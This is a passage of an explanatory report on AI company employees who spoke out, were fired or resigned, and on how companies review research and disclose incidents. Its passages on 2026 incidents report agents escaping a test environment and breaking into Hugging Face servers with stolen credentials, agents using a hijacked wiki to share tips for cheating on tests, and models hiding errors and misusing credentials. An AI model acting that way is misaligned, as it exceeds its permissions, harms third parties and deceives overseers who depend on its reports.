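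The letter also blamed competition between companies and countries, and didn't accuse any employer of wrongdoing. An employee can sign it without mentioning, for example, that her company shortened a safety test. The 2025 exchange had the same limitation, because it was mainly about whether researchers should voice their greatest fear. Company leaders may come to tolerate talk of extinction, which makes their product sound powerful, well before they tolerate a remark about a badly run test.

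Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, took a greater risk in September 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote in support of a colleague who had just resigned that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. A year earlier, Soares had named him as someone who could apparently say such things and keep his job at Anthropic. This is good evidence that a senior Anthropic researcher can state the danger plainly, but weaker evidence that a junior researcher, or one at Google, can do the same.

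### Joining and leaving

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He said publicly that he put the chance of this kind of technology destroying humanity's future in double digits, and that he thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan. He joined anyway because he thought the work could do a lot of good. He took the job and told the public how bad he thought the situation was, which is close to what Bagiński and Buteau had asked for.

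They would still worry that a company will gradually narrow what an employee feels able to do, with each step seeming reasonable at the time. In their account, she starts out wanting to change the company and ends up telling herself that someone worse would take her place. If she is open about her views at the start, others can compare her later statements with them, but her views can still change. In a separate discussion, a researcher who had taken on a secret project at MIRI when he was 23 said he had known it might distort his thinking, but he thought people should sometimes accept that risk.

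In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. Soares and Nanda had already discussed what would happen if many did. Soares thought policymakers would be much more likely to pay attention if all alignment researchers resigned together and blamed the race. Nanda doubted that the resignations would stop the companies from claiming to do safety work. Much ordinary training aims to get models to do what people want, and a company could describe it to policymakers as alignment research. The people who do that work mostly don't think much about extinction and would not quit.

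If only a few people leave, the companies lose some of their most worried employees, and those who stay have fewer allies. The public benefits only if those who leave explain why, which William Saunders did not feel free to do when he first left OpenAI.

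## Employees who spoke out in 2025 and 2026, and what followed

In October 2025, while leading a team at OpenAI, Joshua Achiam criticised the company's latest legal tactics on X. He wrote that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and then said of the tactics, "this doesn't seem great". Over the next year other employees criticised their companies in public, most of them as they were leaving. These cases give some idea of the consequences of speaking out, although it is often hard to tell whether what happened to someone afterwards was punishment.

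### Achiam and the subpoenas

OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal orders for documents or testimony, to seven nonprofits that had criticised it. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), OpenAI wanted their communications about two of its main opponents, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. One of the seven was Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees. OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California law on AI safety reporting that Encode had supported. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

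OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas. Several groups had opposed the company's restructuring after Musk sued over it, and Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating.

Achiam wrote in a personal capacity, and his criticism was mild. He thought OpenAI had a legitimate interest in AI regulation and that Musk was "certainly out to get us", and he said he would not work there if the company lacked a sincere commitment to doing good. But *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the company should avoid anything that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that "people on the inside have to be willing to point it out loudly".

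He considered the subpoenas less serious than the scandal over OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He spoke up anyway because he thought abuse of power grows out of "many small choices that are all borderline" and that nobody resists (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). If he is right, employees who save their goodwill for a larger fight may be allowing abuses that earlier complaints would have prevented.

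His first post got about 570,000 views and the later ones only about 30,000 each, so most readers saw the line about risking his career but missed the praise for OpenAI that followed. Employees who want to make balanced criticism in public have to expect this, which gives those who like their company a reason to say nothing.

Achiam revealed no secrets, since the subpoenas were already public. In 2024 he had objected to the open letter from AI company employees because he thought safety staff should keep confidences, and his post was consistent with that. The greater risk was to his relationships at OpenAI. He had worked closely with its senior executives on government policy, according to *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet The Paper. He had also argued with powerful people before. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that Musk had once called him a jackass in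 front of colleagues during an argument about AI safety. Colleagues thanked him afterwards, and he received a golden donkey statue as a trophy.

OpenAI did not fire Achiam. In February 2026, four months after his post, it dissolved his team and made him chief futurist, a job that involved thinking about the long-term risks and benefits of AI. In July he announced that he was leaving after nine years, and said there was no particular reason. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) described the new job as nominal, because Achiam no longer had a say over new products before their release. OpenAI said the dissolved team's members were still doing similar work.

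Neither Chinese report connects these events with the post about the subpoenas. OpenAI may have reorganised for commercial reasons, as Yicai interprets it, and might have dissolved the team even if Achiam had written nothing. But a manager who wanted to sideline a critic without winning them public sympathy would act in much the same way. A colleague deciding whether to follow Achiam's example could reasonably find his case either encouraging or worrying.

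### February 2026

Several people left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. One OpenAI researcher resigned because she thought the company's planned advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people, and she explained her reasons in a New York Times essay. OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Safety researchers left Anthropic too, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that people whose job was to build safeguards were quitting publicly.

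The researcher who resigned chose when to leave and could explain herself in a newspaper. The executive had to defend herself against an accusation that she had treated a colleague unfairly. Outsiders could not settle that dispute, and it drew attention away from whether erotica was a good idea.

### Coxon resigns, and two colleagues agree with him

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had contributed to his decision. In July, OpenAI's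 agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the platform's servers.

Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His description of OpenAI matches leogao's guess that most people there do not take the danger seriously. They are only two witnesses, but one had stayed and the other had left, so they had different reasons to slant their accounts.

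He left a company that was reportedly preparing to go public as early as October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. It is unclear how much equity he lost by leaving. Any shares he kept would have been worth less if investors had believed his warning. A lawsuit was less of a worry after Anthropic's 2024 promise on nondisparagement terms.

Anthropic replied that it had always been transparent about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The company did not attack Coxon. It would have been hard to call his view extreme, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the New York Times that something would go wrong with someone's AI system. Coxon also testified later and stood by his warning. CBS News had a video of the testimony by 9 October.

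Resignations like his were no longer unusual. Nolan notes that earlier ones had mostly embarrassed OpenAI, and that this time two senior people who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than humans to reliably do what people want. He also wrote that the company was not clearly on track to have such a plan.

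The other was Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Speaking for himself, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers only have methods that "can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks had no survey to support his claim about seniority. If it is true, junior employees who keep quiet to avoid alarming their managers may have misjudged what their managers think.

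Hubinger soon posted a clarification, noting that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its risk report but gave present models little chance of gaining that kind of power. This was consistent with his first post, which was about the next ten years. A CNN story in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* misreported his estimate as under 10%, whereas the post that Nolan quotes says "greater than 10 percent".

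### Whether one exit made it easier for others

Coxon's resignation plainly gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak, but whether it made speaking safer for them is less clear. It might have, because a company already in the news has less to lose from a second critic. Suppose a frank post by Petra about extinction would bring her employer, Halden, 10 units of bad publicity. If a departing colleague has already caused 8 of them, Petra adds only 2 by agreeing with him, and her managers have less reason to be angry with her.

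But the events at Anthropic don't fit this very well. According to CNN, Coxon's thread gained attention after Hubinger, who was more senior, said it was correct. So Hubinger seems to have caused much of the publicity. His endorsement was probably also stronger evidence than the thread, since readers expect people who resign in protest to be alarmed, while those who stay have a financial reason to be reassuring.

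Such statements had already become safer before Coxon left. The July letter on pacing AI research had nearly 1,400 signatures by September. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. Coxon may have reduced the risk a little further for people at Anthropic who were already inclined to speak.

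If so, he lowered it only for statements about the industry's gamble as a whole. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all made statements of that kind, and none of them identified a test that Anthropic had skipped or a manager who had ignored a warning. Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan came closest to a specific complaint. An employee with a small, specific complaint about Anthropic learned little from their example about how her managers would respond.

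### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

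Korbak and Balesni were particularly interested in whether people can monitor AI models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this chain of thought for signs of deception or other problems. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source.

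According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and asked to see their chats on the messaging app Signal. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The security team found that at least some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him.

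OpenAI has given a short, consistent public account of why it fired the three safety researchers. On 1 October it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said the dismissals followed a thorough investigation and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

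The researchers say that OpenAI put little or nothing in writing and gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent |
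| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said the article had damaged their work. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree on limits to models that people cannot monitor. He said he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and kept his managers informed. The three had also heard a rumour about a leaked board memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

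They were more cautious in the letter than in their own posts. In the letter they complained that OpenAI had changed what counted as a sackable offence without telling anyone the new limits. They asked the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups. On X, Balesni called the firing "pretextual" and said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

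### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three, that their jobs involved contact with outsiders, and that the company cited its rules on sensitive information. They disagree about whether any of the three broke those rules and why OpenAI fired them. OpenAI has published no evidence of a violation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in his exit meeting.

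The disappearing messages look bad for the researchers but prove little. People who care about privacy often use that setting, but someone leaking model designs would want it too. If the messages are gone, neither side can easily use them to show what the three told Greenblatt. His employer, Redwood, was one of two organisations OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records about the break-in, so some contact with him may have been legitimate, though that permission would not necessarily have covered the design of a new model.

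OpenAI also had reasons to be strict. The dismissals came weeks after one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging a meeting room that executives used. A company that suspects a leak may keep the details of its investigation quiet to protect other employees or because it expects a lawsuit. In April 2024, OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He too disputed the allegation, saying he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

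Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that their managers had long allowed people to bend, and OpenAI may have enforced it against these three because they had become a nuisance. Checking this would require knowing how OpenAI treated employees who were just as careless with information but had no record of raising safety concerns, and nobody outside the company knows that.

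In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested a promise that it would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they set a deadline of 13 November. Such a letter does not oblige a company to answer.

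None of the three appears to have filed a lawsuit or an official complaint. Laws against retaliation might cover some of what they did, depending on facts that OpenAI and the researchers dispute.

Koch, who helps AI employees speak out, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of self-policing. The researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and its November agreements with four assessors show that it has not abandoned outside assessment.

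### How the dismissals could quiet colleagues

The researchers also feared that their former colleagues would become afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because the company has not told the public exactly what the researchers did wrong. Staff who know only that three people lost their jobs over contact with outsiders have to guess which contact is safe.

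Suppose Halden fires three of Petra's colleagues in the same way. Losing her job would do her 100 units of harm. Before the firings, she put the chance of losing it for discussing a problem with an outside evaluator at 1%. Now she puts it at 6%, so her expected harm has risen from 1 unit to 6. If discussing a problem would fix it, she will still discuss the skipped outside testing (importance 8) and the dangerous release (20), but no longer the shortened safety test (3) or the slow bug reports (2).

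An evaluator would then hear about the most serious problems but no longer get the routine information that shows how a company works from day to day. Nobody has measured whether this is happening at OpenAI. The evidence comes from the three researchers, who had friends inside the company but also an interest in making their dismissal look harmful. Their request for clear written rules is sensible whichever account is right, because such rules would protect confidential designs and careful employees would no longer have to guess what is allowed.

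### Robinson's departure

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Few people were better placed to judge whether the safety reports gave the public a fair picture. But outsiders cannot tell from his judgment of the culture which reports to distrust, or how much. OpenAI had dropped its nondisparagement terms in 2024, so someone in his position could condemn the company in general terms, but ordinary confidentiality would still cover the drafts and test results that might support him. Coxon's warning had the same weakness. Former employees can now often publish their conclusions, but readers have to decide how much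 to trust them without seeing their evidence.

### Who is missing from these cases

These cases include only people who spoke, so they cannot show how many others had something to say and did not. Those who spoke were also unusual. Achiam, Hubinger and Marks led teams and had reputations that would have helped them find other work. Coxon and Robinson were leaving anyway, and the three researchers published their letter after OpenAI had fired them. None was a junior employee who publicly criticised a particular decision and hoped to stay, so these cases provide the least evidence about the employees whose risks matter most for judging why others stay silent.

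According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing, whose wording the company had helped shape. Far fewer have criticised OpenAI itself under their own names while working there. Some of the 394 may have kept complaints to themselves, and others may have thought the company was behaving well in a bad situation.

The known cases are a poor guide to the risk of speaking out. A dismissed researcher has good reason to publicise what happened, while an employee who posts a criticism and suffers nothing gets no press coverage, so the public may overestimate how often companies punish critics. But a manager can also stop inviting a critic to meetings or give her duller work, and she may never be sure why. If these quieter penalties are common, the public may instead be underestimating the risk.

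The public also doesn't usually hear about employees who raise concerns only inside the company. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warnings. They became news after the break-in. If the agents had stayed in their test environment, outsiders would probably never have learned about the warnings.

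## Research that companies review before publication

Research papers are a regular way for employees to tell the public what they have found without resigning or asking permission to talk to a reporter, but the company usually has to approve a paper before they submit it. This pre-publication review is different from peer review, in which a journal or conference asks outside scientists whether the work is sound. Company reviewers may also consider whether a paper would reveal a trade secret, create a legal risk or embarrass the company.

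### From a finding to a paper

Suppose Petra wants to study how often Halden's model gives dangerous medical advice. Her project can fail at any of five steps.

| Step | Who decides | How an unwelcome finding can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | Petra and her manager | She picks something easier to publish |
| Getting data and computing time | Managers | They give them to other projects |
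| Writing a draft | Petra | She softens it before anyone asks her to |
| Company review | Lawyers, policy and press staff, senior researchers | They delay it, ask for changes or refuse |
| Peer review | Outside scientists | They reject it, perhaps for good reasons |

Outsiders see only the papers that get through all five steps. They may learn that reviewers softened a paper if an earlier draft leaks, but no draft exists if Petra never begins the study.

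Company review can influence her choice of topic even if reviewers never reject anything. Suppose a published paper on medical advice would be worth 10 units to her career, and one on making the model better at arithmetic would be worth 6. She thinks the first has a 50% chance of approval and the second 90%. The expected values are therefore 5 and 5.4, so she chooses arithmetic. If her colleagues reason the same way, Halden's reviewers will see very few unwelcome papers and can truthfully say they almost never reject a paper.

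### Google's "sensitive topics"

Reuters found that in 2020 Google began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued topics such as face analysis or categorising people by race. The Reuters report, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), describes a list of dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

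Reuters also identified three papers that Google had asked its researchers to change. One was about recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges". A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version instead says these systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors removed all references to Google products. In the second paper, the authors softened a remark about Google Translate's mistakes.

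The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, and the authors removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law. In February 2021 one of them, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), another Reuters story, lists some of the changes. "Concerns" became "considerations", "dangers" became "risks", and the words "breach" and "sensitive" had to be removed.

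Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said they had edited the paper thoroughly because they found some legal terms used inaccurately. That could explain the removal of "breach", which has a legal meaning, but not the replacement of "concerns".

This is the best documented of the three company cases. Reuters quoted internal webpages, saw a draft and Carlini's email, and heard other correspondence read aloud. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, criticised the interference under her own name. The claim about Google Translate is weaker because it comes from one unnamed source. It is also unclear how common such edits were. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. Three papers are a small share of 200, but Reuters could count only the ones that someone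 told it about.

Dean told staff in February 2021 that the review "is and was confusing", and another executive said that most papers would not need extra vetting under new rules.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft that warned about the models' energy use and the abusive text they learn from. The draft also argued that the models drew effort away from other research and could easily fool people. Emily Bender, a co-author with tenure at the University of Washington, gave the magazine the draft and asked it not to name the Google co-authors, for fear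 of repercussions.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails from both Gebru and Google. Gebru wrote that she had told the policy and press teams about the paper before she began writing, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Her manager's manager then called her to a meeting without explaining why, and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked what was wrong with it, she was eventually told that her manager could read her a confidential document, but that she could not know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply, but says Google ignored it and repeated the order.

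Dean said the authors had given Google one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for comments. He also said the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru then said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone it had consulted. Google treated this as a resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

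Other Google staff disputed parts of Dean's account. Vice reports that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and had approval the next day. It also reports that staff wrote a letter using data on internal reviews to challenge the two-week rule. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

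Dean may still have been right about the science. He later said the paper cited an environmental figure that was "off by close to a factor of a hundred", and Gebru defended the citation. But a reviewer who finds a bad figure can ask for a correction, and the conference was going to review the paper anyway. To show that quality was the real reason, Google would have to show that it held flattering papers to the same standard, and Le Roux's remark is some evidence that it didn't. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" process.

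A version of the paper without Google's name still appeared online in January 2021, and it listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors. Mitchell said through a lawyer that the company had ordered her real name removed. Google fired her in February for moving files outside the company, which she said she had done to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. Bender worried about "a chilling effect" on later research, which would be hard to detect because most of the affected papers would never be written.

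### Google DeepMind's embargo

The disputes of 2020 were mainly about reputation and law, but by 2025 Google also had strong competitors to worry about. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review, with a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked other papers completely, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. It also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming "hostile".

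The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily quotes one of them anonymously as calling a ban on publishing "a career killer for a researcher". DeepMind said that it was updating its policies and remained committed to publishing research. So it is fairly clear that the rules changed, but the evidence that papers were blocked comes only from the scientists' accounts.

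Competition is a serious reason for secrecy. In 2017 Google researchers published the design that today's language models use. Google patented parts of it, but "nobody paid Google for it", the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). This Chinese news article describes a study, led by John Ioannidis of Stanford, of 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. Over half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper. The study didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where AI companies now publish much of their work. Even so, many companies evidently publish little, whether or not they have anything embarrassing to hide.

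This reason justifies withholding a valuable training method better than it justifies withholding a comparison that Gemini loses, since a competitor could often run that comparison itself. Security is a good reason to delay a paper on a rival's vulnerability until the rival has fixed it, but a company afraid of seeming hostile could still want to withhold the paper after the fix. If every company spares its competitors like this, some of the people best able to find flaws in AI models will publish fewer of the flaws they find.

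Some scientists left DeepMind over the restrictions, according to ITdaily. Nolan cites an estimate by the firm Zeki Data that in mid-2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki thinks the publication rules may have contributed to the change, though staff also mentioned low morale and better offers elsewhere. Of those who left in the past year, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies also keep valuable research secret, so most of these people were probably not looking for freedom to publish.

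### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as the jobs it might replace. Wired also reported that at least two members of the economic research team had left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and later joined METR. Futurism's *Closed Book* attributes Wired's account to four sources.

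In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Other outlets made this sound worse. Futurism, in its own paraphrase, wrote that the team was acting like a "propaganda arm". Cunningham's message is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, but the public knows it only through people who described it to Wired.

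Soon after the employee left, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", and that he did not mean "we shouldn't talk about them". A company should try to solve the problems it causes, but if managers preferred papers that came with a solution, they would tend to hold back papers on problems that nobody knows how to solve. Detert and Edmondson found that many employees followed a similar rule without being told to.

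The team's place in the company is another reason for caution. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and is known for political damage control. Chatterji's team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo doesn't name any unfavourable paper that OpenAI blocked, so outsiders cannot compare the published finding with a blocked one.

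Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said he left in 2024 partly because the limits on publishing had "become too much". He wrote that people reviewed OpenAI's work from so many angles that it was hard to publish on everything he cared about. Such a slow and crowded process can hold back research even when no one wants to hide a particular result.

OpenAI does publish on job losses in some form, so the subject is not forbidden. It has sorted more than 900 occupations, covering 152 million jobs, by how AI may affect them, and put 46% in a group that will see less immediate change. It also asks whether entry-level jobs will still give people a chance to learn, and it brings in university economists part-time to lead their own work. None of this settles whether the team had less welcome results that it couldn't publish.

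### Unfavourable findings that companies published

AI companies also publish a good deal that makes their models look bad. Much of it appears in system cards, the reports that companies release with new models to describe how they tested them and what went wrong. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), an AI agent searched public documents for cases of agents misbehaving and found 24 with enough detail to use. Of these, 21 came from recent Anthropic system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most happened in real use rather than in tests, but says the published details are often very limited.

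Anthropic may have seven times as many incidents on the list as OpenAI because it published more, not because its models behave worse. A company that published nothing would have had none. If readers treat such counts as a ranking, every company has a reason to publish less.

In September 2026 OpenAI issued its first six reports under a new disclosure framework. They describe unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this. Four more reports in October covered incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

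A company that publishes some unfavourable findings isn't hiding all of them, but it could still be holding back more bad news than good. Suppose Halden's researchers write 20 favourable papers and 20 unfavourable ones, and reviewers approve 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. The public sees 18 favourable papers and 12 unfavourable ones. Eight of the 10 missing papers are unfavourable, even though the 12 published ones make the company look candid.

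### Why one incident came out and another did not

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents misused somebody else's website or servers. OpenAI says it disclosed the first, a break-in at Hugging Face, the day after it happened. In the other, agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips for cheating on tests. According to CTech, OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks but did not disclose it before Reuters did. Fortune (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI executives pressured employees to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had done so.

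OpenAI said it had handled the two incidents under different procedures. It treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, which called for prompt disclosure. The wiki incident was a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had not done what people intended. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" for publications such as system cards. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI also said the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

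The explanation is plausible, but Hugging Face also knew about the break-in and could have told the public itself, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, whereas it may have expected the wiki incident to stay unnoticed. OpenAI published its first reports under the new framework ten days after Fortune's story about the wiki, which suggests that outside exposure at least sped up their release.

The kind of finding probably also matters. When a company reports that a model cheated on a test, it can use the report to show that it looks for problems, and perhaps that its model is clever. The results that Google and OpenAI reportedly softened or held back are harder to present in a flattering way. A copyright owner could cite Carlini's paper in court, a customer could choose a rival after reading that Gemini did worse, and a politician could use an estimate of lost jobs to argue for a tax on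 AI.

Readers also expect certain documents, so journalists and researchers would ask questions if a company released a major model without a system card. They wouldn't ask about an unpublished paper they had never heard of. Regular incident reports should therefore bring out some findings that once depended on a researcher being willing to argue with reviewers. But the company still chooses which incidents to report, and *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Reuters found Anthropic and OpenAI had sought similar control over outside evaluators' publications. An economist with an unwelcome estimate of job losses would still have to get it through the company's ordinary review.

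## Grantees and outside evaluators who depend on funders and companies

Many researchers outside the AI companies depend on grants, and some need a company's permission to examine its models, though they don't need an employer's lawyers to approve their papers. Few grantees have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise their funders, but a funder can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. A grantee whose application fails may never learn whether the funder disliked her proposal or something she had said in public.

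Suppose Petra leaves Halden and starts a nonprofit that tests AI models. One foundation provides 80% of its income, and the nonprofit will close if it loses more than half. If Petra thinks a critical report has a 5% chance of losing her that foundation's support, publishing it means a 5% chance of closing. If four foundations gave 20% each, and each had a separate 5% chance of leaving, the nonprofit would close only if at least three left, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. But if the other three follow the first, the chance of closing is 5% again.

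### One large funder and its ties to Anthropic

The largest foundation in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving recommends grants, but most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A grantee may therefore have to satisfy both.

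*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay, estimates that this money makes up 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate is rough, since the essay puts the total at $336 million since 2017 but elsewhere gives the same figure for grants to all causes since 2011, and they can't both be right. Coefficient Giving does not dispute the concentration and has published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

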